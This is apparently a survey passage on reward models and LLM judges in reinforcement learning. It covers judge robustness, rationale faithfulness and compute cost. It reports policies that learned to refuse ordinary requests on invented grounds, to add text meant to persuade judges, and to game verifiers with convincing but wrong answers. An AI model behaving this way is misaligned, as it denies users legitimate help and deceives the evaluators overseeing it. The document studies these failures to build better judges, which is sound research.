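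By contrast, the gold-standard scores of policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. An experiment as short as LatentRM's, which trained policies for only 100 steps, would have missed this change. The smaller 1.7B reasoning judge made the hacking milder but did not stop it.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard and what happened to the policy trained against it. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. "Imitation" means the judge learned from the gold standard's written reasoning.

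| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation | 85.1 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

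A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict how well the policies trained against it scored. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the successful 4B reasoning judge did. The two 4B reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning produced high-scoring policies. Reasoning alone was not enough, since an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring brought little improvement.

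The gold standard wrote the rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and a trained one's from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge. Policies trained against the judge with rubrics still hacked it, so having the gold standard's criteria evidently did not make up for lacking its reasoning about each response.

Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B judge to imitate each version. The three judges averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained against the low-effort judge showed the worst hacking. Those trained against the medium-effort judge did better, but on average fell short of those trained against the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge had only 125,000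 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others, so its shorter reasoning may not fully explain its weakness.

### How the best-scoring policy earned its scores

The responses weaken the experiment's apparent case for reasoning judges. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text designed to persuade a judge that the refusal deserved a high score. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy, which worked on gpt-oss-120b as well as on the small judge.

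The policy's strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares a chatbot's responses with those of a fixed opponent. Training had used a different judge, different prompts and no pairwise comparison. The policy, an 8B Llama model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of two far more capable models, Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort (79.8%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and math problems. A second Llama policy, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, behind only o3 on both. It too had learned to write text aimed at the judge, some of which misrepresented what the user had asked for. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so training against a reasoning judge does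 not always produce a policy this deceptive.

Whether the reasoning judges were "more robust" depends on the standard. They prevented reward hacking as measured by gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, but they allowed a complete failure in usefulness to the person asking. Training against the non-reasoning judges failed too, but that failure was visible in low gold-standard scores, whereas the policies trained against reasoning judges scored well.

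One plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold standard picked up its blind spots along with its skill, so text that deceives the judge is likely to deceive the gold standard too. A judge trained without imitation makes different errors, and the gold standard detects when a policy exploits them. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that supervising a judge's reasoning process can matter more than supervising its scores. Both explanations fit the ablations. The study had no human ratings of the responses, so it is also unclear how much the policies actually improved before they started using the deceptive strategy.

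### When the gold standard does not reason

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* finds the opposite result for creative writing. Its gold standard is a 32B Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, which outputs only a verdict. Smaller judges, with and without reasoning, were trained on its labels. Each policy then wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy was trained on that choice with online DPO.

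Although the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At their peaks, the policies trained on verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons under the gold standard. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight settings. Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained on verdict-only judges.

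A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train, even between checkpoints of the same judge. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. For a 4B policy, the best verdict-only judge was the 14B one.

In both studies, the winning judges reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold standard, even though the results seem to contradict each other. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained with GRPO alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. This pattern fits the idea that shared blind spots protect a policy's gold-standard score, although neither study tested it directly. The verdict-only judges were trained to imitate labels, so the two groups differed in training as well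 as in reasoning.

There is a further reason for doubt. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from two pairs of policies and preferred those from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories that the verdict-only judge's policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, so a high score from the gold standard was again compatible with a policy that had learned to write to a formula.

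### Comparisons on writing and math

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B base model against each of two judges, one that writes critiques and one scalar reward model. The critique-writing judge produced the better policy, although it was less accurate on every benchmark. On everyday Chinese writing, it picked the better response 54.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the scalar model, which was trained on much more data. The policy trained against the scalar model sometimes produced gibberish, and explanations of how well it had met the request made up 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the other policy. It scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 to 8.29), but lower on the researchers' own test (2.83 to 3.84), which was scored by a model that tracked human ratings closely.

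The gap narrowed when both policies started from a model that had already learned to write well. In 166 human comparisons, the policy trained with the critique-writing judge won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a lead that could be due to chance. The training algorithms also differed. The scalar model's policy was trained with ordinary GRPO, while the other policy's training compared each response with one picked at random from the same group and gave it +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. This reward cannot drift upward with length or praise as an unbounded score can, so the algorithm may explain part of the gap.

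In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning made a math verifier more accurate, but the policy trained with it learned to hack it. The 1.5B generative verifier reasons before judging whether a final answer matches a known one. Fine-tuning raised its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62 on difficult cases. After about 450 steps of training, the policy's reward from this verifier rose sharply while its reward from GPT-4o, the independent check, fell. The best policy from that run averaged 55.6% on six math benchmarks. The policy trained with the same verifier before fine-tuning reached 57.3% and showed no sign of hacking.

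Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that a written rationale gives a policy more to manipulate, because misleading text in the response can influence the rationale and therefore the verdict, so they recommend verdict-only verifiers for reinforcement learning. But xVerify-3B is twice as large as the hacked verifier and was trained on different data, and the unmodified 1.5B verifier also reasoned and was not hacked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews studies of verifier errors, lists cases of hacking in process reward models and even in a fixed logic-checking program, so omitting the rationale does not guarantee that a verifier won't be hacked.

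### Small changes to prompts and responses

A judge can also fail without a policy searching for its errors. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models on pairs from RM-Bench before and after ten kinds of change. Five altered the prompt, for example with typos or an irrelevant link. The other five altered the responses, for example by translating them, replacing words with synonyms or adding formatting. None was meant to change which response was better. The measure was the change in the Bradley-Terry probability of the better response:

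effect size = average drop in probability / standard deviation of the drops.

If the probability fell by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size would be 0.3. On chat prompts, at least 21 of the 26 models had a statistically significant drop under one or more of the changes. Translation and synonyms caused the largest drops. Math and code judgments were much steadier than chat and safety judgments.

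Neither type of model had a clear advantage in the audit. Three scalar models and one trained with DPO had no significant drop on chat prompts, while all three generative judges had at least two. Of two judges built on Qwen3-8B, the scalar one, from the Skywork-V2 series, had large drops under synonyms and translation (0.35 and 0.44), while the generative one had smaller drops, none above 0.21, but under five of the ten changes. The generative judges were general chat models with no special training as judges, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning reward models.

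These drops matter for training, at least when the training data contains the same disturbances. Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one on clean data and one on altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The larger a reward model's measured weakness, the worse its altered-data policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had picked five of the steadiest and five of the least steady models, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

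### Defenses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete training log of prompts, responses and verifier labels is not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. Detecting hacking therefore requires outside information about correctness. Liu and colleagues got that information from gpt-oss-120b, which the policy had learned to deceive. Their judging prompt already told gpt-oss-120b to penalize text written to win a high score, and adding rules against the policy's particular strategy did not help. They suggest adversarial training, regular updates to prompts and rubrics, and panels of several judges.

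Some generative judges accept empty or misleading responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that prompting judges to reason step by step did not reliably help, but augmenting their training data substantially reduced the problem.

A better judge is fooled less when answers are clearly right or wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school math against judges that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. With the smaller policy, a 1.5B judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 45% to 99%, and a 7B judge's rose from 16% to 47%. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. But the policy's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points in any pairing, so even with the better judges, the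 policy mostly learned to be convincing.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for how far a judge's approval can exceed the truth:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The difference between a policy's acceptance rate and its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so it can be largest for weak policies. In the main experiment, a 4B Qwen3 model judged its own answers to grade-school problems and trained on the verdicts. Zhou kept its accuracy low by having it answer without working through the problems. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference was only 9 points.

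Larger judges and judges from other developers accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of them. Telling the judge to recompute the solution did little. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers, and its supposedly independent solution tended to follow the one it was judging. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the response, it accepted only 1.2%. Under this procedure, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the rate cannot exceed its own error rate, about 7% on these problems. When this procedure was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero.

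RM-R1 similarly instructs the judge to solve a problem before comparing responses, but it does not require the judge to stick to its own answer. Zhou's judge was protected by reasoning that the policy could not influence. This protection is possible when the judge can compare two final answers, such as numbers. Essays and advice have no single answer for the judge to commit to, and the policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b were trained on general requests of this kind.

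## Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives caused the judge's verdict. Only then does it show how the judge reached that verdict. People often confuse faithfulness with whether the verdict is right, whether the reasons are true, or whether the reasons support the verdict.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. A user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two judgments by Qwen3-8B both chose A. One pointed out the conversion error. The other called B's five minutes "factually correct" and criticized B for its presentation and for not using the usual rounded speed of light, although rounding changes the answer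 by less than 0.1%.

Both verdicts are right, and both rationales support choosing A, but only one rationale is true. Neither rationale shows what caused its verdict. The judge that described the error correctly might have picked A because it was listed first, and found the error only afterwards. The false rationale could still be faithful if the point about rounding led to the choice.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

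Most reasoning reward models are trained with a reward for correct verdicts, and both of these judgments would receive the full reward. Training would make both the false claim about five minutes and the correct explanation more likely, because the reward does not depend on whether the reasons are true, support the verdict or caused it.

This matters more for judging than for math, because a judge that picks one of two responses is often right by luck. Suppose it finds a sound reason for its choice on a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Then

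share of right verdicts without a sound reason = ((1 − s) / 2) / (s + (1 − s) / 2) = (1 − s) / (1 + s).

If a judge has a sound reason for half of its verdicts and guesses between two responses at random for the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts have no sound reason behind them. Lucky guesses are much less likely on a math problem with a numerical answer.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. When the model's verdict was right, its critique failed to match the annotator's in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. On math problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some of the mismatched critiques probably made valid criticisms that the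 annotator didn't think of, so the mismatch rates are an imperfect measure of how often the reasons are false.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* turns this kind of comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into separate reasons and dropped the vague ones. The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches them to the human reasons, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. For each example,

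rationale consistency = sum of the match scores / number of human reasons.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotator preferred response B and gave four reasons: A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four reasons, for a score of 75%, and o3-mini found none. o3-mini listed B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label as strengths, and did not count the characters in either response.

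The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40% of the reasons people gave. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure, although the two picked the better response about equally often. These results show only that a judge can be right without giving those reasons. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals, which the results don't show.

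The researchers then trained judges with GRPO, multiplying the usual reward for a right verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the annotator's. This score, called average precision, is higher when the matches come early in the judge's list. If the annotator gave three reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the judge's second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39.

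Rewarding the verdict alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, with different annotators, consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the verdict-only reward and rose to 0.25 with the combined reward, so the decline carried over but most of the gain did not. The combined reward also made verdicts more accurate. A 30B judge scored 82.0 instead of 75.7 on JudgeBench, and 87.1 instead of 84.9 on RM-Bench. A policy trained against this judge scored 69.1 on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0 for one trained against the verdict-only judge. However, policies have scored about 90 on this same benchmark by deceiving the judge.

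*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a simpler reward. A right verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main criticisms overlap enough with the annotator's. The researchers also considered asking a language model directly whether a critique was correct. On 49 critiques they had labeled themselves, GPT-5-mini was right 24 times by this method and 42 times when it compared the critique with the human one. Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for data without them. They had to keep updating MetaRM throughout training, because the judge's critiques changed and MetaRM's predictions otherwise became less accurate.

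The paper reports that the bonus raised a 7B judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven published scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain was smaller than reported. The bonus made a larger difference to policies trained against the judge. Four models compared responses from a policy trained against the judge with the bonus and one trained against the judge without it. On average, the first policy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

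*EnGRICH* keeps more of the detail in each human critique. It starts from 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. One model learns to write a list of the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A right verdict then earns a bonus in proportion to

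2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

A critique that matches three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point too, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so this reward penalizes a false reason more than a missing one.

The same paper compares all three methods on the same base models. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

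| What training rewards | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Verdict and similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods have no clear advantage over rewarding the verdict alone. The similarity reward is slightly ahead on Qwen3-4B and slightly behind on Gemma3-12B. The rationale-consistency reward is not ahead on either, although its judge could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. EnGRICH also has the judge revise some failed judgments, so its lead does not come entirely from its bonus for good critiques. Without the bonus, the Gemma judge still averaged 68.2. The bonus cut the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique from 25.8% to 17.1%. The quality of the key points also matters. When the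 researchers stopped updating the model that writes them, accuracy fell to 66.7, below the verdict-only judge's.

All three methods measure truth indirectly, by agreement with people. They don't check whether the verdict follows from the reasons, and it may not. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried rewarding a judge for its reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

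### Checking reasons without a human explanation

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to compare its own analyses. The researchers sampled several judgments of each pair of responses, took one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one, and taught the judge to prefer the analysis behind the right verdict. In use, the judge writes eight judgments and picks the one whose least certain tokens have the highest average log-probability. It then compares the other seven analyses with that one and decides the verdict by a vote among those it prefers.

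ReflectRM raised the average accuracy of a 4B model on four benchmarks from 72.7 to 76.4, compared with 73.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On two of those benchmarks, replacing the comparison of analyses with a random choice lowered accuracy by one point. These results measure whether the verdict is right. Because the labels for the analyses depend only on their verdicts, the method could not teach the judge to prefer the true rationale about the speed of light to the false one. An analysis with the right verdict still counts as the better one even if its reasons were invented after the fact, although Qin and colleagues argue that learning which of two analyses is relatively better reduces the risk of rewarding such reasons.

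DeCert, the method in *Judging the Justification*, can tell those two rationales apart. It breaks a rationale into separate claims and gives it three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the responses bear out each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the most important issues. A language model lists up to six of these without seeing the rationale.
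- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

For decision support, each criterion has a weight. For science and code the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Anything the rationale leaves open counts against the verdict:

support = (1 + weight of criteria shown to favor the verdict − weight of the rest) / 2.

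This simplified form applies when each criterion either clearly favors the verdict or remains open. A rationale that shows only that A is more correct scores (1 + 0.40 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.40. If it also shows that A follows the instructions better, the score rises to (1 + 0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.65. A score above 0.5 means that the verdict holds even if every open criterion favors the other response.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the soundness, coverage and support scores. In the speed-of-light example, the true rationale scored 0.94 for soundness and 1.00 for both coverage and support, or 0.98 overall. The false one scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for support, or 0.49 overall. Both got full marks for support because both conclusions favored A.

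Sun and colleagues tested the scores by damaging 2,000 judgments in different ways. The table shows the percentage of damaged judgments each score detected.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key issues removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Checking soundness almost never detects a reversed verdict, and checking support usually misses invented evidence, so whether the reasons are true and whether they support the verdict need separate checks. The overall score also fell for 16.5% to 20.5% of judgments after harmless edits, such as adding a true but irrelevant detail.

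To train a judge, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses and used DPO to favor the best judgment over the worst. A right verdict always outranked a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed by more than 0.25. These training pairs carry no information about which response is better, but adding them improved the verdicts of a Llama-3.1-8B judge. The share of RM-Bench pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. Its reasons also matched those of human annotators more closely, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.22 on the measure from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, although training used no human explanations. The share of its stated reasons whose conclusions did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

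DeCert depends on language models for its checking. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important issues, found only 29% of the issues in a set of 500 human-annotated examples. Such checkers look better in math. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step in each of a set of correct solutions with a plausible but illogical one, and all three language models it tested detected 79.8% of the changes.

### Reasoning that decays during training

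If only the verdict earns a reward, training does little to preserve careful checking once simpler habits earn the same reward. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the most visible sign of this was reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other. Such reasons rose from 18% to 62% of the total when the reward covered only the verdict, and fell to 0.05% when it also covered the reasons. The two judges earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

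*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a more complete collapse. Its 8B Qwen3 judges read a research goal and two ideas, then predict which idea did better on a public benchmark. A prediction counts only if it is right with the ideas presented in either order, so guessing yields 25%. Some judges first imitated 170 explanations taken from research papers, after which their accuracy was 37.5%. Reinforcement learning then roughly doubled that accuracy.

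| Training | Accuracy | Independent test set | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no reasoning | 77.1 | 63.4 | None |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 72.7 | 65.9 | Stopped partway through training |
| Imitation, then DAPO | 71.4 | 61.8 | Coherent |
| Imitation, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 67.5 | Shrank to superficial remarks |

The judge trained with DAPO alone, a variant of GRPO, stopped writing any reasoning but still received the reward for correct formatting. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses under 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before its answer. The judge trained with Dr. GRPO, another variant, began giving reasons such as one idea being more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

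The judge with coherent reasoning and the one with superficial remarks were equally accurate on the main test, and the superficial one did better on the independent set. Accuracy therefore did not show which judge reasoned coherently. The result also suggests that long reasoning contributed little to these verdicts, but the judge that skipped reasoning learned directly from labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

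### Changing the rationale to see whether the verdict moves

A researcher has to alter a model's written reasons to find out whether they caused its verdict. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) does this in two ways. One test cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer, and the other inserts an error into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the part that was cut or altered.

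*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the cutting test into a number. It cuts the reasoning at every token, forces an answer each time, and computes

importance = average over all cuts of D(probability of the answer at the cut, probability after the full reasoning),

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.95 after its full rationale. A cut where the probability was already 0.90 adds only 0.007 bits to the total before averaging, while a cut where it was still 0.50 adds 0.21. As the title states, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that reasoning matters by this measure. The paper studied models that answer questions, but most reasoning reward models train on the same kind of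 reward.

The rationale has to be cut off before the judge states its conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already stated its conclusion in the text, and that the verdict token only copies it. The probability of that token at the end of the rationale therefore cannot show how the judge decided.

Several experiments on reward models resemble these tests, and their results are mixed. Chiang and colleagues' judge scored its training examples much more accurately with GPT-4's rationales than with its own, so the rationale clearly influenced the score. But in the DeepSeek team's tests, changing CLoud's critiques barely changed its scores, and LatentRM's scorer can override the written scores. So readers can't assume that a hybrid model's critique determined the final score.

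Another approach is to change something that should not affect the verdict, most simply the order of the two responses. The Llama judge kept its verdict in 61.2% of swapped HelpSteer3 pairs before training with DeCert and in 74.2% afterwards. Even after training, the order evidently influenced the choice in the remaining quarter of pairs, whatever reasons the judge gave.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested how labels affect language-model judges. The judges compared two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program, with no labels, true source labels, reversed labels or a meaningless badge. Changing only the labels substantially shifted both the rankings and the explanations. The explanations could shift toward the label even when the verdict did not change. Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge write notes with quotations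 for each criterion, forbidding later edits, and allowing it to score only from the notes. This makes it more likely that the notes determine the verdict. Zhou's math judge similarly became harder to fool when it had to commit to its own answer first.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the rationale reflects the evidence by making small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs. Each edit changed an important issue, for example by correcting an error. DeCert raised the share of rationales that reflected the change from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for the Qwen judge. This shows that the reasons respond to what is in the responses, but not that the verdict depends on the reasons, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish faithfulness.

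Two other studies looked for causes of the verdict outside the rationale. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the input and concluded that reward models favor internally consistent solutions over ones that address the question. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) replaced part of a judge's internal state with the state from a run in which the two answers were swapped, and recorded how deep in the network this first reversed the verdict. Methods like this could show where a judge's decision forms, but they do not test its written reasons.

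Reading a rationale closely is a poor substitute for these tests. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations from each step of math solutions by small Qwen3 models and measured how much each step changed the probability of the final answer. In one solution, two steps began with a suspected mistake and looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from 52% to 94%. Language models given the solutions were far from reliable at identifying the steps that mattered. A model trained for the task did fairly well on wrong solutions but poorly on correct ones.

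Developers also can't simply reward a model for passing the cutting test. A model can pass by writing so little useful reasoning that its answer becomes a guess, which changes easily wherever the cut falls. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when models solving number puzzles were given two rewards based on cutting, only 41% and 31% of their reasoning steps were informative, compared with 52% under a reward for correct answers alone.

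## What reasoning costs at inference

Writing a rationale takes computation. A developer with a fixed compute budget could instead use that computation to run a larger scalar model or sample more responses, so a gain in accuracy from reasoning does not by itself justify the computation it requires.

### Counting operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it reads or writes:

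operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

A judge with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to give a scalar score to a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens. Generating a 1,000-token rationale takes the same number again, doubling the total to 3.2 × 10¹³. If the judge samples 32 rationales, it processes the input once and generates 32,000 tokens, which takes 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations in total, or 33 times as many as the scalar score. These estimates leave out attention between tokens, which matters more as texts get longer.

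A rationale of 1,000 tokens is realistic. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CAMEL* that a 32B version of RM-R1 wrote about 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. A reasoning judge can still use less compute than a larger scalar model. A 32B scalar model needs 6.4 × 10¹³ operations to read the same 1,000-token input, twice as many as the 8B judge needs to read it and write a 1,000-token rationale.

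### Why writing is slower than reading

Operation counts understate the time that reasoning takes. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to write one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before. The processor fetches the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. An 8B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100, a common AI processor that can move about 2 terabytes per second, needs 8 milliseconds to fetch that much, so 1,000 tokens take at least 8 seconds. Several rationales written at once can share each fetch, but the processor has to store intermediate results for each one, which limits how many it can handle.

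*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* timed a single 8B judge. The judge took 117 milliseconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds to give a verdict with reasoning, about 230 times as long.

### How pairwise judging multiplies the cost

A judge that compares responses in pairs may also need many more judgments. *Reward Reasoning Model* gives formulas for the number of judgments in a round robin, which compares every pair, and in a knockout. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a substitute for the round robin that needs fewer judgments. It picks one response at random as a pivot and compares every other response with it, in both orders.

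| Method | Judgments for n responses | For 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n | 8 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 |
| Random pivot, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 |
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Round robin, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 |

Each pairwise judgment also reads two responses instead of one, and voting multiplies the number of judgments in every row. With five votes per pair, the 28 comparisons in a round robin of eight responses take 140 judgments. A knockout needs the fewest judgments, but its three rounds must run one after another, while all the comparisons in a round robin can run at the same time.

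### Verifying solutions or sampling more of them

The best-of-N comparisons in *Generative Verifiers* did not count the cost of writing the rationales. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted it. They compared generative verification with self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer without using a verifier. The same language model wrote the solutions and the verifications, so they could measure compute in units of one solution:

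C = S × (1 + λV).

Sampling S solutions and verifying each one V times takes S(1 + λV) units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate a solution and λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. The value of λ is 2 for fine-tuned verifiers and 1 for prompted ones, based on the maximum lengths allowed. With λ = 2 and V = 32, each solution takes 1 + 64 = 65 units, so sampling and verifying eight solutions takes as much compute as sampling 520 solutions for self-consistency.

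Singhi and colleagues found that on MATH, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier with 32 rationales per solution matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. When they included the compute used for verification, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier eventually beat its best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. They found the same pattern with other models and tests.

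| Model | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Compute to beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

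The gains for the 70B model are too small to be reliable, because the tests used only 128 MATH and 64 GPQA problems. A 2.5% gain on 64 problems is fewer than two problems. The large amount of compute needed to match self-consistency is a more consistent finding.

Verification was most useful on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier improved on self-consistency by up to a relative 30%. Self-consistency fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, but a good verifier can pick a right answer that appears only once. The fine-tuned verifier also needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

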